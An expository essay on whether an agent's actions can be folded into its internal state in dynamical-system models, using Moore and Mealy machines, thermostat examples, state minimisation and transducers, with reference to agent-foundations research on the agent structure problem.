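# Can an agent's actions be folded into its internal state? Outputs and state in dynamical-system models of agents

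## The parts of an agent model: state, observation, action

Control theory, reinforcement learning and parts of theoretical biology all model an agent as a system inside an environment. At each moment, the agent receives an *observation* from the environment and returns an *action*. It also has a *state*, which is whatever it carries from one moment to the next. The state and the inputs together determine what follows, or the probabilities of what follows if chance plays a part. For a thermostat, the observation is a temperature reading, the action is the heater setting, and the state is whatever trace of earlier readings the device retains.

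A modeller can express this picture mathematically in at least three ways. One is to keep the action separate from the state, with a rule that determines the action from the state. Another is to make the action one more component of the state. A third is to use a single rule that takes agent and environment together from one moment to the next, with no term for actions. The third description is the most compact, but whether it counts as the same model depends on what one wants to know about the agent.

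The question came up in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical accounts of what an agent is. One of its open problems, in Scott Garrabrant's phrasing, is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. That is, if a system reliably steers the world toward some narrow set of outcomes, must it contain something like a world model, a planner and a representation of values? Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* poses this for a dynamical system whose state space splits into a policy (the candidate agent) and an environment. The policy receives an observation, updates its internal state and outputs an action; the environment receives the action, updates its own state and outputs the next observation. A giant look-up table with a row for every sequence of observations could behave just like a well-performing policy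 without having any meaningful structure, so a theorem that gets from behaviour to structure would be valuable. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* examines one candidate, the abstract internal model principle, a theorem about controllers in which no action appears. *Distilling the internal model principle part II* criticises this absence, objecting that the theorem's controller "can't influence the environment". The objection assumes that the action isn't already part of the controller's state.

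### Closed and open systems

A closed dynamical system in discrete time receives no input from outside. It consists of a set W of states and a function h: W → W, the update map. If the present state is w, the next is h(w), the one after that is h(h(w)), and so on.

Myers (2020), in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)*, gets an open system by adding inputs and outputs. The *update function* now takes the present state and an input to the next state, and a second function, the *readout*, takes the state to an output. (In versions with chance, the update function returns a probability distribution over next states.) One of Myers's examples is a population R of rabbits in continuous time, with

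dR/dt = αR − βR,

where α is the rate at which rabbits reproduce and β the rate at which predators eat them. Taken alone the rabbits are an open system, since β comes from elsewhere. Now add a population F of foxes and set β = cF for some constant c, and let the foxes' breeding rate depend on the number of rabbits in the same way. If the remaining rates are constants, the pair (R, F) evolves by itself, and the result is the standard Lotka–Volterra model of predator and prey. The predation rate hasn't gone away. It has stopped being an input and become a function of the joint state, and the same thing happens to actions and observations when an agent meets its environment.

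An open system's inputs and outputs make up its *interface*. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, start from the principle that a system interacts with its environment only through this interface, so nothing else about the system matters from the environment's side. *Polynomial Functors* (2023) describes an outsider using the interface to observe what the machine returns and to feed it inputs that update it. A closed system is a limiting case, which *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces* (2021) describes as an open system with a trivial interface that exposes and receives nothing.

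### Moore and Mealy machines

The two standard types of open system differ in whether the output can depend on the input from the same time step. The definitions below come from *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). In them, A is a set of actions and S (for "sensor") is a set of observations.

A *Moore machine* is a set X of states with two functions:

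- a readout r: X → A, which gives the action from the state;
- an update function u: X × S → X, which gives the next state from the present state and the observation.

A *Mealy machine* is a set Y of states with one function, e: Y × A → Y × S, which takes a state and an input and returns the next state and an output. Virgo and colleagues model the agent as a Moore machine and the environment as a Mealy machine, so actions are the agent's outputs and the environment's inputs.

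In a Moore machine, the present observation cannot affect the present action. It changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. D'Angelo and Libkind (2025), in *Dependent Directed Wiring Diagrams for Composing Instantaneous Systems*, say that the state shields the output from the input. In a Mealy machine, the present observation can affect the present action, because e computes the output from both the state and the input.

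Agents can also be of the Mealy type. *The Agent Function*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, describes an agent that buys toilet paper for a household. Each day it observes the price and the number of rolls in stock. Under one of its rules, the agent orders 48 rolls when the price has dropped below 90% of its 20-day average and the household has under 60 rolls left. The average has to come from memory, while the price and stock are observed that day, so the order depends on both the state and the present observation. The textbook therefore gives its agent a function *remember*, from state and observation to next state, and a function *do*, from state and observation to command.

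This vocabulary does not imply that a system deliberates. Virgo and colleagues ask readers to interpret "actions" and "updating" in purely dynamical terms, as descriptions of how a system couples to its surroundings and changes over time. Their definition admits even a doorstop, which has one state, one action and one observation. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) exclude the doorstop by requiring an interface to have at least two actions and at least two observations.

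### Joining the two halves

Suppose the agent is in state x and the environment in state y. One time step of the coupled system goes like this:

1. The readout gives the action, a = r(x).
2. The environment takes the action and returns its next state and an observation, (y′, s) = e(y, a).
3. The agent updates on that observation, x′ = u(x, s).

Put together, these make a single function from pairs to pairs:

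h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

This h is the *joint update map*. Its type is X × Y → X × Y, so the coupled system is closed, and neither A nor S appears in the type. The formula for h still uses the action r(x), but a table of which pair follows which doesn't show where the action was. Baltieri and colleagues also treat the coupled pair as a system with no inputs, but their joint process has the actions and observations as its visible output. So closing the loop doesn't require discarding the actions, and keeping only the map on states is a separate decision.

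Using one machine of each type avoids a circularity. D'Angelo and Libkind give an example with two small machines whose states are numbers x and y. The first adds its input to its state, the second replaces its state with its input, and each outputs its state. Both are Moore machines, and if each one's output becomes the other's input, the joint update map is (x, y) ↦ (x + y, x). Starting from (1, 0), it gives (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2), (5, 3), so x runs through the Fibonacci sequence. If both are instead Mealy machines, each outputs its new state immediately. When the first machine receives input a, it outputs a + x. The second passes that value straight back as the first machine's input, so a = a + x. This equation has no solution unless x is zero, in which case every a solves it. Making either machine a Moore machine removes the circularity, because its output is then available before its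 input arrives.

As Virgo and colleagues say, whether the agent or the environment is the Moore machine is a modelling choice. They could have made both sides Moore machines, with a slight loss of generality, or swapped the two types with only small changes to what follows. *Tycho* (2026), which concerns the turn-based games of the AI benchmark ARC-AGI-3, instead models the environment as a Moore-style machine, in which the player's actions update an underlying state and that state produces the grid the player sees. In Altair's setting, both sides have a readout from their own state, but the policy updates on the observation before it acts. Over one full cycle, its action therefore depends on the old state and the new observation, as in a Mealy machine. The difference between the two types is partly a matter of where one starts the cycle.

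*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that the common practice of modelling both agent and environment as Moore machines is insufficient for explaining agency, because nothing in the formulation distinguishes the two. It places the important boundary between levels of description inside the system. The formulation is indeed symmetric, and Virgo and colleagues accept this. On their view, an observer decides to treat one of the machines as an agent with a goal. I don't think the symmetry is a problem for the question of folding actions into states, since that question needs an interface and a direction across it, not an account of which side deserves to be called the agent.

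### A thermostat that counts

A small example makes the definitions concrete. Take a thermostat whose state m is 0, 1 or 2 and counts consecutive cold readings. A cold reading raises m by one, up to a maximum of 2, and a warm reading resets it to 0. The heater is on only when m = 2, so a single stray cold reading doesn't switch it on. As a Moore machine:

- X = {0, 1, 2}, S = {cold, warm}, A = {off, on};
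- r(0) = off, r(1) = off, r(2) = on;
- u(m, cold) = min(m + 1, 2), and u(m, warm) = 0.

The room is a Mealy machine whose state y is its temperature in whole degrees. In each step, the room warms by one degree when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The observation is "cold" if the new temperature is below 20 and "warm" otherwise. Starting from m = 0 and y = 20, the coupled system runs as follows.

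| Step | m | Heater | Room before | Room after | Reading | New m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | off | 20 | 19 | cold | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | off | 19 | 18 | cold | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | on | 18 | 19 | cold | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | on | 19 | 20 | warm | 0 |

After four steps the pair is back at (0, 20), and the cycle repeats for ever, with the room between 18 and 20 degrees.

In steps 1 and 2 the heater is off, but the thermostat is in different states. After a cold reading, m = 0 becomes 1 and the heater stays off, while m = 1 becomes 2 and the heater comes on. A room that starts at 19 degrees therefore falls to 18 before recovering if m = 1, but to 17 if m = 0. (Starting at 19 with m = 0 requires someone to reset the counter by hand, because in normal running a room at 19 degrees has just produced a cold reading.) So the present action doesn't determine the state, and two states with the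 same action can have different futures.

Baltieri and colleagues describe a controller with the same feature. It has three memory states, α, β and γ, and two actions, "reset", which sets the environment to a fair coin flip, and "hold", which leaves it unchanged. The controller resets in α and holds in both β and γ. After each reset, it holds once or twice, then resets again. An observer who sees only "hold" can't tell whether the controller is in β or γ, even though its state affects what it does next.

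For the thermostat and its room, the joint update map takes (m, y) to (m′, y′) by this rule:

- y′ = y + 1 if m = 2, and y′ = y − 1 otherwise;
- m′ = min(m + 1, 2) if y′ < 20, and m′ = 0 otherwise.

The rule reproduces every temperature and counter value in the table. It specifies that the room gets warmer whenever m = 2, but it doesn't include a heater.

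## Two ways of folding an action into a state

Faustino's *Distilling the internal model principle part II*, the post which objects that the theorem's controller can't influence its environment, also summarises the setting of the agent structure problem. In words, the summary includes the policy's action on the environment. But it then describes the two halves as functions of these types (in the notation used above):

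- policy: X × S → X
- environment: Y × A → Y

As written, the policy and the environment can't be connected. The environment needs an action as input, but neither function returns one; the policy's function returns only a policy state. The policy likewise needs an observation, which neither function returns.

One way to fold an action into the state is to let the whole policy state be the action, so that the state set X and the action set A are the same. Another is to add a readout r: X → A, which maps each state to an action.

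*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, the post that Faustino summarises, includes the readout function r. Altair composes it with the update function u to get the policy, π(x, s) = r(u(x, s)), which has type X × S → A. Faustino's summary seems to give the type of u instead, which returns the next state but no action. π alone doesn't return the next state, so a full description needs both functions. One commenter on Altair's post similarly distinguishes the actions an agent takes from the computation that decides on them, and expects both to matter.

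Making the state and the action the same set limits the agent's memory to what a single action can encode. For simplicity, Altair lets each action be a single bit, so a policy whose state is its action has only two states and can remember one bit. The counting thermostat has the same problem because it needs three states but has only two heater settings. One could enlarge the set of actions so that the thermostat sends its counter value (0, 1 or 2) to the room. The room's rule would then have to include "warm up if the number is 2", which was previously the thermostat's readout. That works for this room, but the thermostat could no longer control a heater with an ordinary on/off switch.

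### Storing the action

People use "absorbing the action into the state" to describe two changes with very different consequences. *Storing the action* makes it one component of the state, alongside whatever else the agent remembers, and keeps the readout, the function that picks out that component. *Dropping the readout* keeps only the update function or the joint update map, so nothing identifies which part of the state is the action.

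If the agent is already a Moore machine, storing the action only requires replacing each state x with the pair (x, r(x)). The counting thermostat's states become (0, off), (1, off) and (2, on). The number of states and the timing stay the same, and the readout is now a projection, a function that returns one component of a pair.

A Mealy agent is harder, because its action depends on an observation that hasn't arrived when the step begins. Suppose the agent is a function g: X × S → X × A, which takes a state and an observation and returns the next state and an action. The standard construction turns it into a Moore machine as follows:

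- the states are the pairs (x, a) in X × A;
- the readout is r(x, a) = a;
- the update function is u((x, a), s) = g(x, s);
- the starting state is (x₀, a₀), where x₀ is the old starting state and the modeller chooses a₀.

When both machines receive the same observations s₁, s₂, s₃, the Mealy machine outputs a₁ in the same step as it receives s₁. The Moore machine has to output a₀ in that step, while s₁ moves it to a state whose second component is a₁, which it outputs in the next step. The Mealy machine's actions are therefore a₁, a₂, a₃, and the Moore machine's are a₀, a₁, a₂. The function u never uses the old value of a. Each step overwrites a, which is stored only so that the readout can return it.

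An edge detector from Della Vedova and Facchinetti's *Finite State Machines* (2022) shows the shift. It reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs 1 whenever the newest symbol differs from the one before, and it always outputs 0 for the first symbol. For the input 0 1 1 1, it outputs 0 1 0 0. With a₀ = 0, the converted machine outputs 0 0 1 0, and the last 0 of the original output follows one step later.

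The new machine has at most |X|·|A| states but often needs fewer, because after the start it can only reach pairs that g returns. The edge detector has three states and two outputs, so the bound is six. Its transitions lead to four different pairs, and the starting state adds a fifth. *Finite state machines*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, gives a different bound, in which a Mealy machine with N states and k bits of input may need up to 2ᵏ·N states as a Moore machine. The Mealy machine has 2ᵏ·N transitions, and each leads to one pair.

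The two bounds can be far apart. Lee and Seshia's *Introduction to Embedded Systems* describes a parking garage counter that receives two one-bit signals (a car arriving, a car leaving) and reports the count only when it changes. For a garage with ten spaces, the counter has 11 states and 12 possible outputs (the numbers from 0 to 10, and no report). Multiplying states by outputs gives a bound of 132, while counting transitions gives 44. The construction uses only 22 state-output pairs, because each count can occur only with a report of that count or with no report.

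No construction can avoid the delay if the original machine's present action depends on its present observation. A Moore machine's present action never does, a property that Lee and Seshia call strict causality. They therefore call the converted machine "almost equivalent" to the original. In the other direction, every Moore machine has an exactly equivalent Mealy machine.

Other texts leave out the "almost". Otto, in *Automata and Grammars*, counts a Moore and a Mealy machine as equivalent if the Moore output is the Mealy output with one fixed symbol in front, and states that every machine of either type has an equivalent of the other type. *Moore machines* (2002) follows a convention of Hopcroft and Ullman's in which a Moore machine outputs its symbol after the transition, from the state it has just reached, and reports that the two types perform the same class of translations. These texts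 agree on the mathematics. An extra symbol at the front is harmless when a machine translates a finished string, but it can matter for an agent, because an agent's outputs affect its later inputs.

### The delay in a closed loop

The simplest possible thermostat has one state and no memory. It turns the heater on when the reading is "cold" and off when it is "warm", in the same step as the reading. Since X has one element and A has two, X × A has two elements, and the converted machine has the states "off" and "on". Its state is the heater setting, and each reading determines the setting for the next step.

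Both thermostats control the same room. It follows the same rules as before, except that it now outputs its temperature at the beginning of the step, because the one-state thermostat needs the reading before it can act. The room therefore has to be the Moore machine here. Each run starts at 20 degrees, with the two-state thermostat in "off".

| Step | One state: reading | Heater | Room after | Two states: reading | Heater | Room after |
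| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | warm | off | 19 | warm | off | 19 |
| 2 | cold | on | 20 | cold | off | 18 |
| 3 | warm | off | 19 | cold | on | 19 |
| 4 | cold | on | 20 | cold | on | 20 |
| 5 | warm | off | 19 | warm | on | 21 |
| 6 | cold | on | 20 | warm | off | 20 |

The one-state thermostat keeps the room at 19 or 20 degrees. With the two-state thermostat, the room swings between 18 and 21, and the thermostat and room return to their starting states after six steps. In steps 3 and 6, even the readings differ. "The same behaviour up to a delay" therefore describes what the two machines do when they receive the same observations. Inside a loop, a late action changes the observations that follow, so the two histories can differ by more than a shift in time.

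The delay can also disappear without any change to the thermostat. Suppose the room outputs its new temperature at the end of each step, as in the earlier example. The two-state thermostat starts in "off", the room falls to 19 and outputs "cold", and the heater is on in the next step. The temperatures are now 19, 20, 19, 20, as with the one-state thermostat. The coupled system of Virgo and colleagues uses this order of events. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) make a related point about models of environments in *AI in a vat*. If an environment's output doesn't depend on the action of the same step, the output takes place before the action, and they treat this as a convention for numbering the time steps. So the one-step delay is real for a room with a given order of events, but a modeller who is free to choose that order can remove it.

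The state can also store much more than the last action. Rosas and colleagues prove that the entire history of actions and outcomes always works as the state of an environment model, provided that future actions don't affect present outcomes. This keeps all the information, but the state grows at every step. When actions take effect after a delay, reinforcement learning adds only the pending actions to the state.

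### Lossless for which question?

Whether a folding loses anything depends on what one wants to ask afterwards. Call a folding *lossless for a question* if the folded model is enough to answer it. Equivalently, two models with the same folded form never have different answers. Five questions about agents matter here:

- Which states will this agent and this environment pass through from a given start?
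- Do two agents behave alike, giving the same actions for the same observations?
- What would this agent do in a different environment?
- What would have happened if the agent had taken another action?
- What goal, if any, does the agent pursue?

Storing the action leaves all five recoverable, as long as the environment's own function is still available. For a Moore agent, the pairs (x, r(x)) are new names for the old states. For a Mealy agent, running the converted machine in place of the original delays the actions, which the table shows can matter. But the new machine's next state is g(x, s), so anyone who knows which component is the action can reconstruct the original machine exactly.

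If we drop the readout instead but keep the joint update map h, we can still answer the first question by starting from the pair (x, y) and applying h repeatedly. If we keep only the update function u, we can't answer even that question, because u gives the agent's next state for each observation but nothing determines what the agent does to the room. Della Vedova and Facchinetti define state as an encoding of everything about the past that affects how the system reacts to current or future inputs. A stored action meets this definition only because a readout returns it. With only u, it affects nothing, and any procedure that merges indistinguishable states would remove it.

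The next two questions use two devices as examples. One is the counting thermostat, which turns a heater on when its counter reaches 2. The other controls a cooler in a hot climate. It has the same counter and update function, but its readout is on for m = 0 and m = 1 and off for m = 2. Its room cools by one degree when the cooler is on and warms by one degree when it is off. In both cases the room warms when m = 2 and cools otherwise, so the two joint update maps are identical. Given the same readings, the devices issue opposite commands at every step, but neither u nor h can distinguish them.

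If the second device is moved to the cold room and connected to the heater, its command at 20 degrees with m = 0 is on, so the room warms to 21 and the reading is "warm". The counter then stays at 0 and the heater stays on, so the temperature rises by a degree every step. The original thermostat in the same setup keeps the room between 18 and 20 degrees. Predicting what happens in a new environment therefore requires the readout, even with a complete record of the old environment.

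Rosas and colleagues study how to test AI agents in simulated worlds before deployment, so they have a practical reason to move an agent between environments. They define an interface by the probabilities of sequences of outcomes given sequences of actions. A simulation that needs less computation can replace one that needs more if both generate the same interface, because no agent could then tell them apart. Without the actions, we could not specify what the two simulations must agree on.

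The effect of an action the agent didn't take may depend on parts of the environment that the agent never uses. Suppose the heater has a third setting, "high", which the counting thermostat never selects. In one room "high" warms the air by two degrees, and in another it trips a fuse and the room cools. Both rooms have the same joint update map with this thermostat. Storing the action can preserve the difference, but only if the model includes all the pairs in X × A. Three counter values and three settings make nine pairs, of which the thermostat uses three. The other six, including (0, high), are unreachable. Applying the joint update map to (0, high) and a room at 20 degrees gives the room's response to "high". Deleting the unreachable pairs saves space but loses this information, so the smallest machine with the right behaviour isn't always the best one to keep.

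Goals are a partial exception, because one way of attributing them doesn't mention actions. Virgo and colleagues specify a *good set*, the combined states of agent and environment that count as successful regulation. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty collection of good states that the joint update map never leaves. Suppose the good set for the counting thermostat is all pairs with the room between 18 and 20 degrees. The four pairs in its cycle, (0, 20), (1, 19), (2, 18) and (2, 19), form such a collection, and h alone is enough to check this. But the check shows only that the agent and the room together stay within the good set. The heater and the cooler both pass, and so would a device that did nothing in a room that stayed between 18 and 20 degrees on its own. The observer also has to supply the good set, because h doesn't contain it.

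A more demanding account of goals does need the readout. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, begin with a machine that has an update function and no outputs. An observer can interpret its states as beliefs by assigning each state m a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states of some imagined world. The interpretation is consistent if, after every input, the new state's distribution is the one Bayes' theorem requires. Biehl and Virgo call a machine with a consistent interpretation a Bayesian reasoner and say that it "is not an agent", because it has no goal and no actions to pursue one with.

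To attribute a goal, they use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a decision problem with hidden states, actions, sensor values and rewards. Its optimal policy π* gives the best action for each belief. A machine with readout ω counts as solving the problem if its beliefs are consistent and, for every state m,

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

The equation requires the machine's action in state m to be the best one given the belief that m represents. In their worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is the first of two. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Swapping the two outputs without changing the update function makes the equation fail in every state, so the machine no longer solves that problem under that interpretation.

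Without the readout, there is nothing to put on the left-hand side of the equation. Biehl and Virgo's definition of consistent beliefs allows an observer to make up actions for a machine even if it has no outputs, but they point out that such actions exist only in the interpretation and have no effect on the actual environment.

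## Which internal states differ once outputs are removed

Removing the readout also changes which of an agent's states count as different. Take a Moore machine with update function u and readout r, and let w be any finite sequence of observations. Write u*(x, w) for the state that the machine reaches from x after receiving all of w. Formally,

u*(x, ε) = x and u*(x, s·w) = u*(u(x, s), w),

where ε is the empty sequence and s·w is the sequence that starts with s and continues with w. Two states x and x′ are *behaviourally equivalent* if r(u*(x, w)) = r(u*(x′, w)) for every w. Someone who can feed the machine any observations and watch its actions then has no way to tell whether it started in x or in x′.

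### Partition refinement

There are infinitely many sequences w, so checking them one by one would never finish. For a machine with finitely many states, Moore's partition-refinement algorithm gives the answer in finitely many steps:

1. Put two states in the same block if they have the same output.
2. Within each block, look at where each observation leads. Keep two states together only if every observation sends both of them to the same block.
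3. Repeat step 2 until no block splits. The remaining blocks are the classes of equivalent states.

The University of Cambridge's *Sequential Logic Simplification* uses a procedure of this kind to simplify Moore machines, with one new state for each final block. (The notes describe the split in terms of transitions *from* another block. The test has to use transitions *into* it, because states with different pasts can have the same future.)

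The k-th round of splitting separates states that k observations can distinguish. If a machine has n states and at least two different outputs, the splitting starts with at least two blocks and ends with at most n. Each round that splits anything adds at least one block, so there are at most n − 2 such rounds. At most n − 2 observations are therefore enough to separate any two states that aren't equivalent.

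*Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes a history in which Sangiorgi traces the minimisation algorithm to work by Huffman in 1954 and Moore in 1956. Sangiorgi also considers the algorithm closely related to bisimulation, the notion of equivalence that computer scientists later adopted for interacting processes.

### A thermostat with an idle bit

Suppose the counting thermostat also has a parity bit p that flips between 0 and 1 at every step and affects nothing else. The state is now a pair (m, p), which gives six states. The counter m works as before, and the heater is still on only when m = 2.

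Step 1 of the algorithm puts the four states with m = 0 or m = 1 in an "off" block and the two with m = 2 in an "on" block. In the first round, a cold reading sends the states with m = 1 to the "on" block but leaves those with m = 0 in the "off" block, so the "off" block splits. There are now three blocks, one for each value of m. In the second round, a cold reading sends all of block 0 to block 1, and all of blocks 1 and 2 to block 2. A warm reading sends every state to block 0. No block splits, so the six states reduce to three.

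Without outputs, all six states start in a single block. Every observation leads back into that block, so the algorithm stops at once with one class. If the device instead outputs its whole state, all six states start in separate blocks and stay there. The table adds two more readouts for the same device.

| Output | Blocks after step 1 | Final classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Parity bit | 2 | 2 |
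| Heater setting | 2 | 3 |
| Heater setting and parity bit | 4 | 6 |
| Whole state | 6 | 6 |

The update function is the same in every row, so it doesn't by itself determine how many states differ in behaviour. Two of the rows correspond to ways of folding the action into the state. One makes the whole state the action, as one reading of Faustino's summary requires. This keeps all six states distinct and makes the idle bit part of what the agent does. The other drops the readout, which merges states that differ in the idle bit or the counter.

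The six states remain distinct even though they fall into a single class. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) points out that one can still define transition-preserving maps between closed systems. Similarly, a modeller who sees the thermostat's whole transition table can still tell m = 0 from m = 1. But without a readout, the modeller has no reason to ignore the parity bit rather than the counter, because grouping the states by m and grouping them by p both respect the transitions. The detectability condition in the abstract internal model principle provides a basis for such a choice by treating the controller's state as the output.

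### Behaviour as a function

The *behaviour* of a state x is the function that takes each sequence w to the action r(u*(x, w)). Its type is S* → A, where S* is the set of all finite sequences of observations. For the counting thermostat, the three behaviours are:

- from m = 0, the heater is on after every sequence that ends in two cold readings, and otherwise off;
- from m = 1, it is also on after the one-reading sequence "cold";
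- from m = 2, it is also on after "cold" and after the empty sequence.

*Coalgebraic Tools for Bisimilarity and Decorated Trace Semantics* (2015) notes that, for Moore machines, deciding behavioural equivalence reduces to checking whether two functions are equal. A machine without outputs can be treated as one whose output set A has a single element, and there is only one function from S* to a one-element set. All states of all such machines are therefore equivalent, whatever their update functions.

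Two states can be proved equivalent without writing down their functions. According to *Matching-Logic-Based Understanding of Polynomial Functors and their Initial/Final Models Revisited* (2026), which treats the case of two outputs, it is enough to find a relation that contains the pair, relates only states with equal outputs, and still holds after any input. For the thermostat with the idle bit, one such relation pairs (m, 0) with (m, 1) for each m. The heater setting is the same in both states, and any reading leads to another related pair.

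In the other direction, *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) shows that every function from S* to A is the behaviour of some Moore machine with no unreachable or redundant states. The machine is finite if the function β is *regular*, meaning that only finitely many different functions arise from β by fixing the first few observations. For the thermostat, three arise. For a device that turns the heater on whenever cold readings so far outnumber warm ones, infinitely many do, one for each possible difference between the two counts, so no finite machine has that behaviour. (Control theory's minimal realisations of linear systems apply the same idea to states that are vectors.)

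### Keeping the behaviour and discarding the state

The joint update map keeps a system's states and drops its outputs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) does the opposite, using *transducers* that describe only a system's external behaviour. A transducer from I to O is a pair (p, t), where p is a probability distribution over outputs, and t takes an input and a possible output and returns another transducer. The definition refers to itself, which a technique called coinduction makes legitimate. Equivalently, a transducer assigns to each sequence of n inputs a probability distribution over sequences of n + 1 outputs, where outputs never depend on later inputs. The extra output arises because the first output comes before any input, as in a Moore machine.

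The thermostat gives three transducers:

- π₀ outputs "off", becomes π₁ after a cold reading and stays π₀ after a warm one;
- π₁ outputs "off", becomes π₂ after a cold reading and π₀ after a warm one;
- π₂ outputs "on", stays π₂ after a cold reading and becomes π₀ after a warm one.

The version with the idle bit gives the same three. McGregor and colleagues note that different machines can give rise to the same transducer, since even renaming the states produces a different machine. Something like a state survives, because π₁ is the behaviour that remains after one cold reading, but it includes only what could affect later outputs.

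If outputs are random, t must depend on the output as well as the input. For example, a device might choose 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss before it starts, then output that digit forever. Its transducer's first output is 0 or 1, each with probability ½. After a 0, it becomes the transducer that always outputs 0, because the first output has revealed the result of the toss. McGregor and colleagues describe such a system as a mixture of two transducers, and the mixture's weights change by Bayes' rule.

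They aim to study a system's goals without looking inside it. They couple the agent's policy (a transducer from observations to actions) to a *teleo-environment*, which takes actions and returns observations, along with a signal of success or failure that the agent can't see. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. Biehl and Virgo's test for goals assigned beliefs to the machine's internal states, whereas this one needs only behaviour and is very permissive. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), the same researchers report that every system has some interpretation of this kind, possibly a trivial one, and that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when the policy is deterministic.

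That last result can fail when memory is limited. One of their examples builds on a game theory puzzle about an absent-minded driver who has to take the second exit but can't remember passing the first. A driver with no memory and no randomness makes the same choice at both exits, and so always fails. Leaving with probability ½ at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a memoryless driver can do. A driver with one bit of memory can always succeed, so whether the random policy is optimal depends on how many memory states the driver has. To express such limits, McGregor and colleagues return to machines with at most n memory states and consider the transducers these machines produce.

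### The smallest world model

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas and colleagues also use the word "transducer", but theirs does have memory states. The system they model is the environment, so the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations (possibly combined with rewards). In the notation used so far, a *world model* is a sequence of environment states y₀, y₁, y₂, … that meets two conditions. The first is that the present state and action contain everything relevant to the present observation:

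p(sₜ | y₀…yₜ, a₀…aₜ, s₀…sₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | yₜ, aₜ).

The second is that future actions do not affect the states so far. A transducer is a world model in which the next state depends only on the present state, action and observation. Rosas and colleagues distinguish four types.

| Type | The observation may depend on | The next state may depend on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mealy | state, action | state, action, observation |
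| Input-Moore | state | state, action, observation |
| Output-Moore | state, action | state, action |
| I-O Moore | state | state, action |

The last column matters only when chance is involved, since in a deterministic model the state and action already determine the observation. Suppose someone deals cards one at a time from a shuffled deck. If the model's state is the set of cards left, the next state depends on which card is dealt. If the state is the order of the deck, the next state is the same order without the top card. Both models give the same probabilities for what a player sees, but the state represents the player's knowledge in the first model and the actual deck in the second. Rosas and colleagues associate the output-Moore type with physical processes, whose evolution the agent's observations don't affect.

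Merging equivalent states can shrink a world model that is larger than necessary. In a stochastic model, two states can be merged if, for each action, they give every observation with the same probability and, after each action and observation, lead to each class of states with the same probability. The paper's formal definition of bisimulation compares the probabilities of the observation and the next class separately, which is too weak for the Mealy type. Suppose two states each output 0 or 1 with equal probability, after which the first repeats its digit forever and the second repeats the opposite digit. The separate probabilities match, but the first state produces 0 0 0 or 1 1 1 and the second produces 0 1 1 or 1 0 0. The paper's definition of a reduction does condition the next state on the observation, so it does not merge these two states.

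For a deterministic machine with a fixed starting state, merging equivalent states and deleting unreachable ones gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour. Rosas and colleagues show that this fails for random machines. For example, one model of the device that tosses a coin and then repeats a digit has three states: "undecided", "always 0" and "always 1". No two are equivalent, so there's nothing to merge. But a modeller can get the same outputs with two states by deleting "undecided" and starting the device in each of the others with probability ½.

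To detect this redundancy, Rosas and colleagues list, for each possible history, the probability of producing it from each state. In the order above, the history "0" gives the vector (½, 1, 0) and "1" gives (½, 0, 1). Any longer history gives one of these two vectors or zero, so the vectors span only two dimensions even though the model has three states. If the dimension equals the number of states, no smaller transducer can generate the same interface. If it is lower, a smaller one may exist, but Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding it. If negative "probabilities" are allowed, every finite model can be reduced until its number of states equals the dimension, but one can then no longer simulate the model by sampling one state after another or interpret its states in the usual way.

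A firmer result holds for *predictive* world models, whose states contain no information about future observations beyond what the past provides. The two-state model of the digit device isn't predictive, because its starting state fixes the digit before anyone has seen it. The smallest predictive model, called the *ε-transducer*, has one state for each group of histories that give the same probabilities for future observations under every sequence of future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that every predictive model of the interface reduces to the ε-transducer once equivalent states merge. For the digit device, the groups are "no digit yet", "0 so far" and "1 so far". A model of what an agent inside the simulation could have learned therefore needs three states, though two are enough to run the simulation.

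### A lookup table and a planner

A planner can do the same job as the counting thermostat. It counts consecutive cold readings up to 2, predicts a penalty for each heater setting and chooses the setting with the lower penalty. The penalty for heating is 3, and the penalty for leaving the heater off is 2 for each cold reading counted. For counts of 0, 1 and 2, the penalty for "off" is therefore 0, 2 and 4, so the planner chooses off, off and on.

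Suppose we run the planner on every sequence of up to ten readings and record its final action each time, giving a table with 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 rows. A second device stores the readings it has received and returns the action in the matching row. For its first eleven actions, it behaves exactly like the planner.

A model without outputs can describe the two sets of states and how readings lead from one state to another, but it can't show that the devices behave alike. A model without states can't distinguish the devices, because over those eleven actions both have the same transducer. Minimisation would also remove the difference between them. If the table had a row for every finite sequence, partition refinement would sort its rows into the planner's three classes.

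Determining whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure therefore requires a model with both outputs and sufficiently fine-grained states. If the planner compares costs inside its readout, it has the same Moore machine as the plain counting thermostat. The readout maps three counts to two settings, and this function is the same whether the device compares costs or uses a three-row lookup table. The model captures the planning only if the state includes the predicted costs or the steps that produce them.

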